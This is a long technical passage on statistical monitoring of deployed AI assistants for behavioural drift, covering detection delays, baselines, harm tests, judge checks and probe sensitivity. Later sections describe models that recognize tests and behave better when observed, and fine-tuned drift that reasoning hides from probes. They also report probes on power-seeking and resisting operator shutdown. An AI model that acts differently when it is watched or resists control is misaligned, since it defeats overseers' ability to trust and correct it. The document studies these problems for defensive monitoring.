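| Change in the flattery rate | KL divergence | Delay in scored replies | Days at 100 scored replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 0.00099 | about 11,600 | 116 |
| 5% to 8% | 0.0081 | about 1,430 | 14 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.0207 | about 560 | 6 |

These figures depend on three assumptions: the rate jumps from one value to the other between one reply and the next rather than rising gradually, the company knows both values, and the replies after the change are independent.

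The size of the change affects the delay far more than the false-alarm rate does. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many replies. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10 to the numerator, which adds 285 replies to the delay for a rise to 8%. Tolerating more false alarms therefore speeds up detection only a little. Scoring more replies is more effective, and scoring all 10,000 replies a day would cut the delay for a rise to 6% from 116 days to just over one day.

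### How accurate the formula is

The formula leaves out some smaller terms. Shin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average delay of

ln(threshold)/KL + *V*/KL² + 1

where *V* is the variance of the log factor after the change. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the second term is about 284, so the limit is about 1,710 replies.

A well-tuned monitor is much faster than the table suggests. Shin and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of a rate that rose from 50% to 60%, with a target average run length of 500. The formula predicts a delay of 309 observations, but a CUSUM set up for the true new rate, with its threshold tuned by simulation, had a worst-case average delay of 91. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM if the distributions before and after the change are known.

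The formula overestimates so badly because it assumes a threshold equal to the run length, and a tuned CUSUM needs a much lower one. The gap narrows in relative terms as the run length grows, but slowly. At 100,000 it is still large:

| Change in the flattery rate | Delay by the formula | Delay of a tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 11,600 | about 3,600 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,430 | about 690 |
| 5% to 10% | 560 | about 310 |

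A company that doesn't trust its model of the old data enough to tune CUSUM loses surprisingly little speed by using Shiryaev–Roberts with the guaranteed threshold. Detecting a rise to 8% would take roughly 800 replies at worst. In the simulation, the e-detector version of Shiryaev–Roberts performed well even though the researchers specified only that the new rate would be between 51% and 99%. When the change came late, it was often faster than the tuned CUSUM, probably because its sum of many bets had already built up some money.

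Detection still takes longer when the company doesn't know the new rate. If it tunes its CUSUM for a rise to 8% and the rate rises only to 6%, the alarm takes roughly 6,000 replies instead of 3,600. A single bet on 8% without restarts would probably never raise an alarm, because it loses money at 6%. CUSUM eventually raises one because it keeps restarting, and a lucky streak is more likely at 6% than at 5%. Splitting the money among bets on several rates also works for e-detectors, since an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Shin and colleagues used 69 such bets to monitor the Cavaliers' wins and losses. Zhou and colleagues used the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with bets learned from the data.

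### Rare events

Detecting a change in something very rare takes far longer. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in 1 of every 100,000 replies, and the rate doubles. This is a larger proportional increase than a rise from 5% to 8%, but almost every reply is harmless at both rates and so provides almost no evidence. The divergence is about 0.0000039, so with a threshold of 100,000 the formula gives a delay of about 3 million replies. That is 82 years at 100 scored replies a day, or 10 months if the judge scores every reply.

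However, an average run length of 100,000 is the wrong target. A monitor that raised an alarm at every leaked address would meet it exactly, since leaks normally occur once in 100,000 replies. After the leak rate doubled, it would raise its next alarm after an average of 50,000 replies, sixty times sooner than the formula predicts. But that alarm would show only that a leak had occurred, which an ordinary rule can detect, and would be hardly any evidence that the rate had doubled.

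A monitor can distinguish a doubling in the leak rate from ordinary bad luck only if its average run length before a false alarm is much longer than the usual gap between leaks. If the company scores all 10,000 replies a day and accepts one false alarm per 100 million replies, or about every 27 years, a tuned CUSUM would take about 1.2 million replies to detect the doubling. That is four months, during which the assistant would leak about 25 addresses.

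No procedure avoids this problem, because the evidence comes from the leaks themselves. Even a single bet that happened to start on the day of the change, with a threshold of only 20, would need about 775,000 replies. For events this rare, investigating each one makes more sense, or tracking something more common that tends to precede them, such as any reply that quotes from customer records.

### When the old rate is unknown

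Everything so far assumes the company knows the old rate, or at least an upper limit on it. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) extends e-detectors to cases where neither the old nor the new distribution is known. The extension also covers changes in either direction, so the same monitor could detect a fall in flattery.

For every possible constant rate, the method runs a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of bets against the claim that the rate has always had that value. The monitor outputs the smallest of these sums and raises an alarm when that sum reaches the threshold, which means that no constant rate explains the data well. If the rate rose from 5% to 8%, the replies after the change are evidence against a constant 5%, those before it are evidence against a constant 8%, and both are evidence against any constant rate in between.

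With a threshold of 100,000, the average run length is still at least 100,000, and the probability of a false alarm within *t* observations is still at most *t*/100,000. If the change comes late enough, the delay also approaches the formula's value as the threshold grows.

At realistic thresholds, the delay can be considerably longer than the formula gives. Saha and Ramdas simulated yes-or-no scores whose rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, with a threshold of 100,000. The formula gives a delay of 132 observations, but the median for a conservative version of their detector was 314. In another experiment, with a threshold of 1,000, normally distributed measurements shifted by one standard deviation after 500 observations. The average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 13.8 by the formula and 28.5 for an earlier method based on confidence sequences. The formula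 can thus underestimate the delay for a company that doesn't know its rates, though it can overestimate it for one that does.

A change soon after monitoring starts may be impossible to detect. If the assistant sends 100 scored replies at a rate of 5% and all later ones at 8%, its record looks almost exactly like that of an assistant that has always flattered 8% of the time. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on what any detector can achieve in this situation, provided that it has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α whatever the constant rate is. If the change comes after *T* observations, the probability that the detector *ever* raises an alarm is at most

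(*T* × KL(*p*, *q*) + ln 2) / ln(1/α)

The divergence here takes the old rate *p* as its first argument, and is about 0.007 for an old rate of 5% and a new rate of 8%. With *T* = 100 and α = 5%, the limit is about 46%. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the detector needs more examples of the old behaviour and the assistant no longer produces them.

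## Gradual drift, harmless change and the choice of baseline

A company has to record enough examples of the old behaviour before anything changes. That record is the baseline, and the company must decide whether to keep it permanently or replace it as new data come in. The detection delays calculated so far apply to abrupt changes. When a change is gradual, the choice of baseline can determine whether a monitor detects it at all.

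### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one period, such as the assistant's first month. A rolling baseline comes from recent data, such as the previous 30 days, and moves forward every day.

Suppose the flattery rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. The company compares each day's rate with the mean of the previous 30 days. Those days are on average 15.5 days in the past, so the gap is always 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 percentage points.

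| Day | Flattery rate | Gap from the previous 30 days | Gap from the original 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.31 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 7% | 0.31 points | 2 points |
| 200 | 9% | 0.31 points | 4 points |

On each of these days, the gap is too small to justify an alarm from a rolling monitor with a tolerance of 1 point. Lowering the tolerance wouldn't help much, because if the judge scores 200 replies a day, the daily share typically varies by about 1.5 points through chance alone, which is five times the gap.

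For any steady rise, the gap equals the daily increase multiplied by the number of days between the midpoints of the baseline and current periods. A company can therefore make a rolling baseline more sensitive to slow change by moving it further back. Comparing this month with the same month last year would give a gap of 7.3 points and remove most seasonal effects.

Rolling baselines also absorb abrupt changes. If the rate jumps from 5% to 8%, the gap is 3 points on the first day and shrinks by 0.1 points a day. It reaches zero after 30 days, so the alarm stops within a month even if staff ignore it.

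Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor with rolling baselines that the US retailer Target uses to check product recommendations. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of recommendations on a scale of 1 to 10, and each low score counts as an alert. To detect gradual decline, the monitor compares the last 7 days with the last 30. It issues a warning if the share of alerts is at least 10 percentage points higher over the last 7 days, or if the mean score is at least 1 point lower.

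The middles of these two periods are only 11.5 days apart. In one production run, the share of alerts was 28.4%. If it rose from there by 0.8 percentage points a day, the difference between the two periods would be 9.2 points, just too small to trigger a warning, yet after 60 days more than three quarters of the recommendations would be alerts. The check can detect drift that happens within a few weeks, but detecting slower drift requires an older baseline.

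A fixed baseline would detect both kinds of change, but it becomes outdated. If the company launches a new product line or deliberately makes the assistant warmer, the assistant will differ from its first month for good reasons, and the alarm may never stop.

### Ten small releases

The same problem occurs when a company tests each new version against the one before it. Suppose the flattery rate starts at 5%, the company accepts any release that raises it by no more than 1 percentage point, and each of ten releases raises it by 0.5 points. All ten pass, and the rate doubles to 10%. If the company had compared each release with the original results, the third would have failed because the rate had risen by 1.5 points in total.

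Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the comparison for the next trial, so effectiveness can decline over several generations. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo, which amounts to keeping a frozen reference.

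Software makes the problem more pressing because companies can update it often. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of updates under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that didn't limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that limited this rate kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

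An approval rule also has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. A company could approve a release unless a test shows that the rise exceeds 1 point, or approve it only if a test shows that the rise is below 1 point. The table gives the probability of approval under each rule, for an old rate of 5% and tests with a 5% error rate.

| Rule | Replies scored per version | No change | Rise of 2 points |
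|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless the test shows a rise above 1 point | 1,000 | over 99% | 76% |
| Approve unless the test shows a rise above 1 point | 10,000 | over 99% | 9% |
| Approve only if the test shows a rise below 1 point | 1,000 | 27% | 0.5% |
| Approve only if the test shows a rise below 1 point | 10,000 | 95% | under 0.1% |

Under the first rule, a smaller test makes a bad release more likely to pass, which gives teams an incentive to collect less data. The second rule requires the team to collect enough data to show that the release is acceptable. With very large tests, however, ten rises of 0.5 points would pass under either rule, so the company also needs the frozen reference.

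### Agents that are supposed to learn

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and rolling baselines in a simulation where agents had to change to stay accurate. Five agents built on GPT-4o-mini each started with the answers to a different fifth of 50 questions and learned the rest by asking one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as the answer to "what is the weather today?" would. Agents that always kept their first answer to a question fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than guessing.

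At each step, the researchers reduced all the agents' answers to a single number that reflected how the group's behaviour had changed. They plotted this number on a control chart, which raises an alarm when a value is too many standard deviations from the mean of a reference period. The chart raised repeated alarms when its limits were fixed after step 300, although the agents were only learning. The values mostly stayed within limits based on the previous 200 steps.

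The rolling limits also adjusted to harmful change. When one agent's answers gradually got worse, the monitored number mostly stayed within its limits while the other agents' accuracy fell and remained lower. Switching to a CUSUM that takes its reference from recent data would not solve this, because the reference would also adjust to lasting change.

Helm and colleagues note that monitors can also miss slow change that someone makes deliberately. They conjecture that no monitor can catch all harmful drift without flagging some legitimate learning.

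The researchers prove a limited version of this for rolling baselines but offer no proof for monitors in general. The proof assumes that normal values are independent and always have the same distribution, which they acknowledge is untrue even in their own simulation. It also assumes, rather than derives, how strongly changes in the agents' answers affect the monitored number. Their simulations tested only one kind of chart on one number, which they calculated from the whole run, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have.

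The conjecture is convincing for a monitor that measures only how far behaviour has moved. If learning and deterioration change that measurement by the same amount, no alarm rule based on it can tell them apart. But a company can measure something that learning and deterioration affect differently. In the simulation, 40 questions had answers that never changed, so agents could learn new facts and still answer these correctly. A fixed baseline for accuracy on those questions would not have triggered alarms over the learning, and the researchers' own accuracy scores showed the decline that the rolling limits missed. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since some harm may not affect any score the company tracks, but it shows that the trade-off depends on what the monitor measures.

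### Testing for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose testing for harm directly. The user chooses a *loss*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad one output is. The *risk* is the average loss to expect. A change is harmful if

current risk > starting risk + tolerance

and harmless otherwise, however different the outputs look. This tolerance therefore limits harm, whereas the one used by Richter and colleagues limits any difference between two models' scores.

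The support company permits flattery, so it might not count flattery as a loss. It could instead assign a loss of 1 to any reply that agrees with a customer's false claim, such as a mistaken belief that the warranty covers water damage, and 0 to all others. Suppose 2% of replies do this at first and the company tolerates a rise of 1 point. The test has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, calculate an upper limit on the starting risk from a labelled sample. If 200 of 10,000 replies have a loss of 1, this limit is about 2.3%.
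2. During monitoring, use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower limit on the current risk.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 2.3% + 1% = 3.3%.

If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A small baseline sample makes the test less sensitive. With 20 bad replies in a baseline of 1,000, the upper limit on the starting risk would be about 3.1%, and the alarm would require a lower limit above 4.1%.

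Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They distorted the images in several ways, including blurring them, drawing zigzags over them and shifting the digits. Only shifting was consistently harmful, although it arguably looked the mildest, so the apparent size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its harm.

The main practical difficulty is that the test needs correct labels, although they can arrive late. Someone has to check whether each sampled reply agreed with a false claim, which takes longer than noticing a compliment.

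### Why old data delay an alarm

When the risk can keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor its average since the start. Like any average over a whole run, it responds slowly to change. Even if the company knew the exact rates, the wait until the average reached the limit would be

days before the change × (limit − old rate) / (new rate − limit)

If the daily share of replies that agree with false claims jumps from 2% to 5%, an average over all days since deployment takes 50 days to reach a 3% limit after 100 days at 2%, and 200 days after 400. GLIDE's documentation page *Monitors* calls this effect inertia and suggests averaging only the most recent batches. A 30-day average would reach the limit in 10 days, no matter how long the assistant had been in service.

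Averaging the last 30 days in this way differs from using a rolling baseline because the company still compares the average with a fixed limit based on the original 2%. Slow change therefore accumulates until the average reaches the limit. The disadvantage is that an average over a shorter period includes fewer replies, so it varies more by chance.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk has exceeded a limit at any single step, even if the average since the start has not. The size of their monitor's bet on each new loss grows with how far the average of past losses is above the limit, and is zero while that average is below it. A long run of low losses can therefore delay the first useful bet, and their analysis confirms that detection takes longer when the change comes later.

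Basing the bets on recent losses reduces the detection delay but makes false alarms more likely. The lifetime limit on false alarms still holds if recent losses determine only the size of the bets.

Timans and colleagues also tried the monitor on a model that classified land use in satellite images. They trained the model on 11 years of images and ran it on the next five, during which land use changed. Their monitor had the shortest delays of those with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the average loss with the limit was faster, but sometimes raised the alarm before the true risk had crossed the limit.

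### Adding machine labels to human ones

Human labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few of them with many machine labels. Suppose a judge model marks 9% of 1,500 replies as agreeing with a false claim. People check another 100 replies and find 4 such cases, while the judge model finds 7. Its rate is 3 percentage points too high on those 100, so the corrected estimate is 9% − 3% = 6%.

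On average, the correction removes the judge's bias, however inaccurate the judge is. Adding the judge's labels to the human ones makes the estimate more precise only if the judge's errors are small or consistent enough, so the method uses past data to decide how much weight to give the judge's labels. Otherwise, the procedure is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a small model answering questions from standard benchmarks. Each step provided one item with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, they added harder questions that the model could not answer correctly.

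| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Harder questions begin | 200 |
| Average risk since the start crosses the limit | 280 |
| Alarm with human and machine labels | about 500 |
| Alarm with human labels alone | about 530 |

The machine labels saved about 30 steps out of 250, a useful but modest gain. Better labelling models saved more, with the average alarm at about step 509 for a small open model and step 450 for GPT-4.1. The machine labels could not remove the first 80 steps of delay after the change, because the average risk was still within the limit during those steps.

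The monitor that produced these delays was also fairly permissive. By default, the researchers allowed a 25% lifetime probability of a false alarm, and allowing only 5% would make alarms later. In a similar test on images with increasing noise, the risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with machine labels and 800 without them.

In the question-answering test, the questions became harder but the model did not change, so there was no behavioural drift by the definition used here. The alarm was still correct, because users were getting more wrong answers. A test for harm can show a company that it needs to act, but the company needs separate error rates for each type of question to find out whether the model or its traffic is responsible.

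### Decline from the first turn

All these methods assume that the baseline comes from a period when the system worked well. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* describes dialogues with no such period, because the models' performance deteriorated from the first turn. In each 100-turn dialogue, a simulated user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked questions with exact answers, such as how many crates were left. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20.

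Accuracy declined even when the questions stayed easy. In those dialogues, it was between 10% and 14% over turns 21 to 100. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, accuracy was between 82% and 86%.

A baseline taken from the first 20 turns of these dialogues would already include most of the decline, and with a rolling baseline, 10% accuracy would soon count as normal. Measuring consistency wouldn't help much either. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same prompt fell only from 79% to 64%, and that drop came long after most of the accuracy was lost. The wording of its reasoning became slightly more consistent.

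In another of the study's experiments, users revealed short maths problems piece by piece. Keeping GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies in its context reduced its success rate from 90% to 69%. The study then replayed finished sessions as a single stream, switching partway through from sessions without those replies to sessions with them. With thresholds set to allow false alarms in 5% of unchanged streams, the best detector caught the switch 6.7% of the time, hardly better than chance.

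Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. Suppose accuracy is normally 80% and a monitor tests the average over 20 turns once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest drop it would detect with 80% probability, depends on how many conversations it combines:

| Conversations combined | One test | A test at each of 67 turns |
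|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

Combining conversations also gives a company a better baseline. It can compare accuracy at turn 15 this month with accuracy at turn 15 last month to see whether the usual decline has become worse. However, if the decline has been equally severe since the first day, comparing the assistant with its own past cannot reveal it. The company then needs an outside standard, such as a fixed minimum or the models' results with a correct summary. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the user can replace the starting risk plus tolerance with an absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy.

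The models in this study are small or old by current standards, and the tasks required them to track exact quantities, so the collapse may be much smaller in other deployments. Any system that declines from the start would have the same baseline problem.

### Who sets the tolerance and approves a new baseline

Statistics can't determine how much change is acceptable. At 10,000 replies a day, a tolerance of 1 percentage point allows 100 more replies of the monitored kind every day. That may not matter if the replies contain compliments, but it probably does if they contain false assurances about a warranty. So the decision should involve people who understand the consequences for customers, as well as those who run the monitor.

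At present, operators mostly set their own limits. In GLIDE, the user sets the limit. Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds as initial heuristics, chosen to balance sensitivity against alert fatigue, and have not yet tested how quickly the thresholds detect drift or how often they cause false alarms. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods.

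Drug regulation offers one model. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, researchers following US guidelines should consider two limits and use the stricter one. One limit preserves part of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest difference that matters to patients. The first limit still needs a fixed reference, because if three successive drugs each kept half of the previous one's effect, the third would have only one eighth of the original effect.

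The same article notes that researchers may choose a wide margin to avoid the time and cost of a very large trial. A team releasing an AI model has a similar incentive, since halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of replies it has to score. Someone outside the release team should therefore set the tolerance before the team has any results. If the system could seriously harm people, a regulator may need to approve it too.

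Approving a new baseline requires similar care, because all the drift so far then counts as normal behaviour. A rolling baseline does this automatically every day. A fixed baseline needs a rule for when to replace it, and a deliberate change to the assistant is a good reason to do so.

Suppose the flattery rate has risen from 5% to 8% since the company told the assistant to be warmer. Before accepting 8% as the new baseline, the company can run the old and new instructions on the same probes, with everything else unchanged. If the new instructions account for only 2 points of the rise, the approved baseline should be 7%, and someone still has to explain the remaining point. The company should keep the original results, so that whoever approves the next baseline can see the total change since the beginning.

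## Noise, changed judges and drift that does not show

If the company runs the same probes with the old and new instructions, the two flattery rates would differ a little even if the instructions had no effect. A larger difference could arise if the judge's provider updated it between the two runs. Even if the rates are the same, the assistant may have changed in a way that doesn't show in its answers to those probes.

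### Comparing a model with itself

Kaplan worked out how small a change a set of probes can detect, then tried the method on models with deliberately induced drift. The probes cover three traits. The self-interest set has 30 paraphrased questions about whether a model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The oversight set has 30 paraphrased questions about whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. The third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply as aligned or not aligned. Hedged replies to the self-interest questions count as not aligned.

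Drift is the percentage-point difference between two versions of a model in the share of aligned replies. Each comparison pairs the two versions' replies to the same probe, so differences in difficulty between probes don't add noise.

To measure how much scores differ by chance, Kaplan had every version answer every probe twice and compared the two sets of replies. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference is zero. In 40 such comparisons on self-interest, a typical difference was about 3 points, but rises and falls largely cancelled out, so the average was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

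The *minimum detectable drift* follows from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects drift if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly that large, half of all measurements would fall short by chance. For 80% of them to pass, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

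minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The table shows this figure in percentage points, for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

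The models differ mainly because they start at different rates. With reasoning on, Qwen gives an aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes, and Llama to about 63%. The variance for a rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.05 for Qwen and 0.23 for Llama.

As with live replies, detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point drift on Llama, or on Qwen without reasoning, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 basic questions instead of 30.

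Many published results are probably too small for their tests to detect reliably. Studies of open models often report misalignment rates under 1%, and a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of telling 0.4% from 0.9%. In Kaplan's data, replies to paraphrases of the same question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three.

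### More questions or a better judge

A company with a limited budget can add questions or pay for a better judge. To find out which helps more, Kaplan broke down the variance of the self-interest comparisons by cause. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%.

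The highest figure for the judge's share of the variance is 16%. A perfectly consistent judge would remove that share and reduce the standard error by 8%. Going from 30 basic questions to 36 would do the same. If the judge's share is 2%, one extra question would reduce the standard error as much as a perfectly consistent judge.

Kaplan (2026) found much the same with scores from 1 to 7 in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested whether methods for running a model more efficiently make its answers worse. The judge's inconsistency caused 8% of the variance on one model and 12% on another. With 220 prompts, the margin of error was 0.11 rating points, and reducing it to 0.05 would have taken about 1,100 prompts.

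These figures cover only random errors, which can change when the judge scores a reply again. A judge that makes the same mistake every time looks consistent. In a check on medical advice, the judge in Kaplan's drift study labelled every correct answer safe but recognized only 77% of the harmful ones. At those rates, any measured rise in harmful answers would be 23% smaller than the real one, and if such answers are rare, the company would need about 30% more questions to compensate. When the current judge regularly misses the behaviour in question, a better one helps more than the variance figures suggest.

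Extra questions help only if they concern a trait that changes. In the preliminary run where Kaplan's overall score did not show the drift, the aligned share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and 16 on oversight, but by only 2.6 points over all seven traits, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Even if the other five traits had stayed the same and all seven had counted equally, the average would have fallen by only 4.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Picking the traits that changed most tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions on these two for the main experiments. The aligned share on self-interest then fell by 12 points.

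Averaging over topics can hide drift in the same way. *Who Drifted* simulates an assistant that becomes less helpful only on creative tasks. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when its more expensive judge scored 30% of the replies. With the same amount of scoring, a monitor that ran a separate e-process for each topic and trait detected the decline in 72% of runs.

### Drift hidden by reasoning

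Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized dataset. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. Kaplan measured drift against a version trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change a model. Such training reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, for example.

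Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same trained versions with this feature on and off. The drift figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of aligned self-interest answers. The last column shows how far the model's activations had moved in the direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement after fully harmful training.

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal reading |
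|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the drift with reasoning on was not detectable. Its 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a fall of much more than 3 points is unlikely. However, the two versions ran on different servers, which alone can shift a reading by up to 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a 30-point fall. On medical questions, 2% of the model's answers were harmful with reasoning and 42% without. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points at the same 75% harmful share.

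A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of this drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, the drift at 75% shrank from 21 points to 5. Filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, seemed to reduce it too, from 23 points to 15, but that result is less certain.

The model does not seem to have hidden bad intentions when it reasoned, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, and that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect again. Reasoning also brings every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences, but this can't explain a 30-point gap.

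A monitor that scored this model's answers with reasoning on would have correctly raised no alarm, because users were getting nearly the same answers as before. But turning reasoning off would have exposed them to the full drift. Providers do change reasoning settings. Anthropic, for example, lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code in March 2026. A company should therefore run its fixed probes both with reasoning on and with it off, or at the lowest level the provider allows, especially before it shortens reasoning to save money.

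Internal readings would have revealed the change, but they again moved after harmless training too. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, without making the model's self-interest answers less aligned. Two training runs on the same data also gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full movement. An internal alarm would be hard to interpret without a harmlessly trained version for comparison.

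Another clue in the outputs was how often the model ran out of tokens before answering. The unmodified Qwen almost never reached its 8,000-token limit. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the probes, and the version trained on harmful advice on 40%. A monitor can count unanswered questions without a judge, although the count hardly distinguishes harmful training from harmless. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, which probably hid part of the drift.

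It is unclear how much of this applies to the far larger models behind commercial assistants. Both of Kaplan's models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, all the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, and most shares of harmful data were tested with only one training run. Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates. Earlier researchers trained a larger Qwen model on medical advice that was all harmful and found misaligned answers when reasoning was turned on. That agrees with the last row of the table, but they did not try intermediate shares, where Kaplan found the drift hidden.

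### Models that recognize tests

Probes can also miss drift if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Many models can probably distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's activations.

Models seem to act on that recognition less often. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how 25 models behaved when they believed someone was observing their replies and when they didn't. Only five had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites a study that found models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test.

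Two judges rated Kaplan's probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Yet answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted as much as answers to the others. Tests came up most often in Qwen's reasoning, on 75% of probes, when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful advice, and that condition produced no drift.

These results offer some reassurance about accidental drift, but Kaplan did not test a model that hides a change on purpose. This is possible, since researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

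A model that gets better at recognizing tests is a bigger problem for drift monitoring than one that always behaves a little better in them. Suppose a new version flatters customers in 8% of its replies, up from 5%, but recognizes more of the company's probes and flatters in only 4% of its answers to those. The probes would show an improvement, but scores on live replies would show the rise, and the discrepancy would give the company a reason to investigate. The company can also make its probes harder to recognize by drawing them unpredictably from real customers' questions.

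### When the judge changes

Live scores and probe scores both depend on the judge, which is usually a model that another company can update without notice. *Who Drifted* proposes checking the judge with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors. The monitor records the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
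2. After every five live replies, the current judge scores one anchor again, picked at random.
3. A second e-process bets that the gap has changed, while the main one continues to bet that the assistant's replies have got worse.

All scores run from 0 to 1. The method rescales each gap to *g* = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2, and *q* is the average of *g* for the original judge. A bet that the judge has become more lenient multiplies its money by 1 + λ(*g* − *q*), where the stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge used to score 0.1 above humans on average, *q* is 0.55. If it now scores an anchor 0.3 above the human score, *g* is 0.65, and a stake of 1 multiplies the money by 1.1. A bet that the judge has become stricter reverses the sign of *g* − *q*. Five traits and two directions make ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the lifetime risk of a false alarm within 10%.

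The anchors and their human scores never change, so nothing the assistant does can affect this second e-process. The monitor then combines the two alarms:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | No drift |
| Live replies only | The assistant changed |
| Anchors only | The judge changed |
| Both, the anchors first or at most *W* replies later | The judge changed |
| Both, the anchors more than *W* replies later | The assistant changed |

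The waiting period *W* is there because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live replies, and that alarm may come first.

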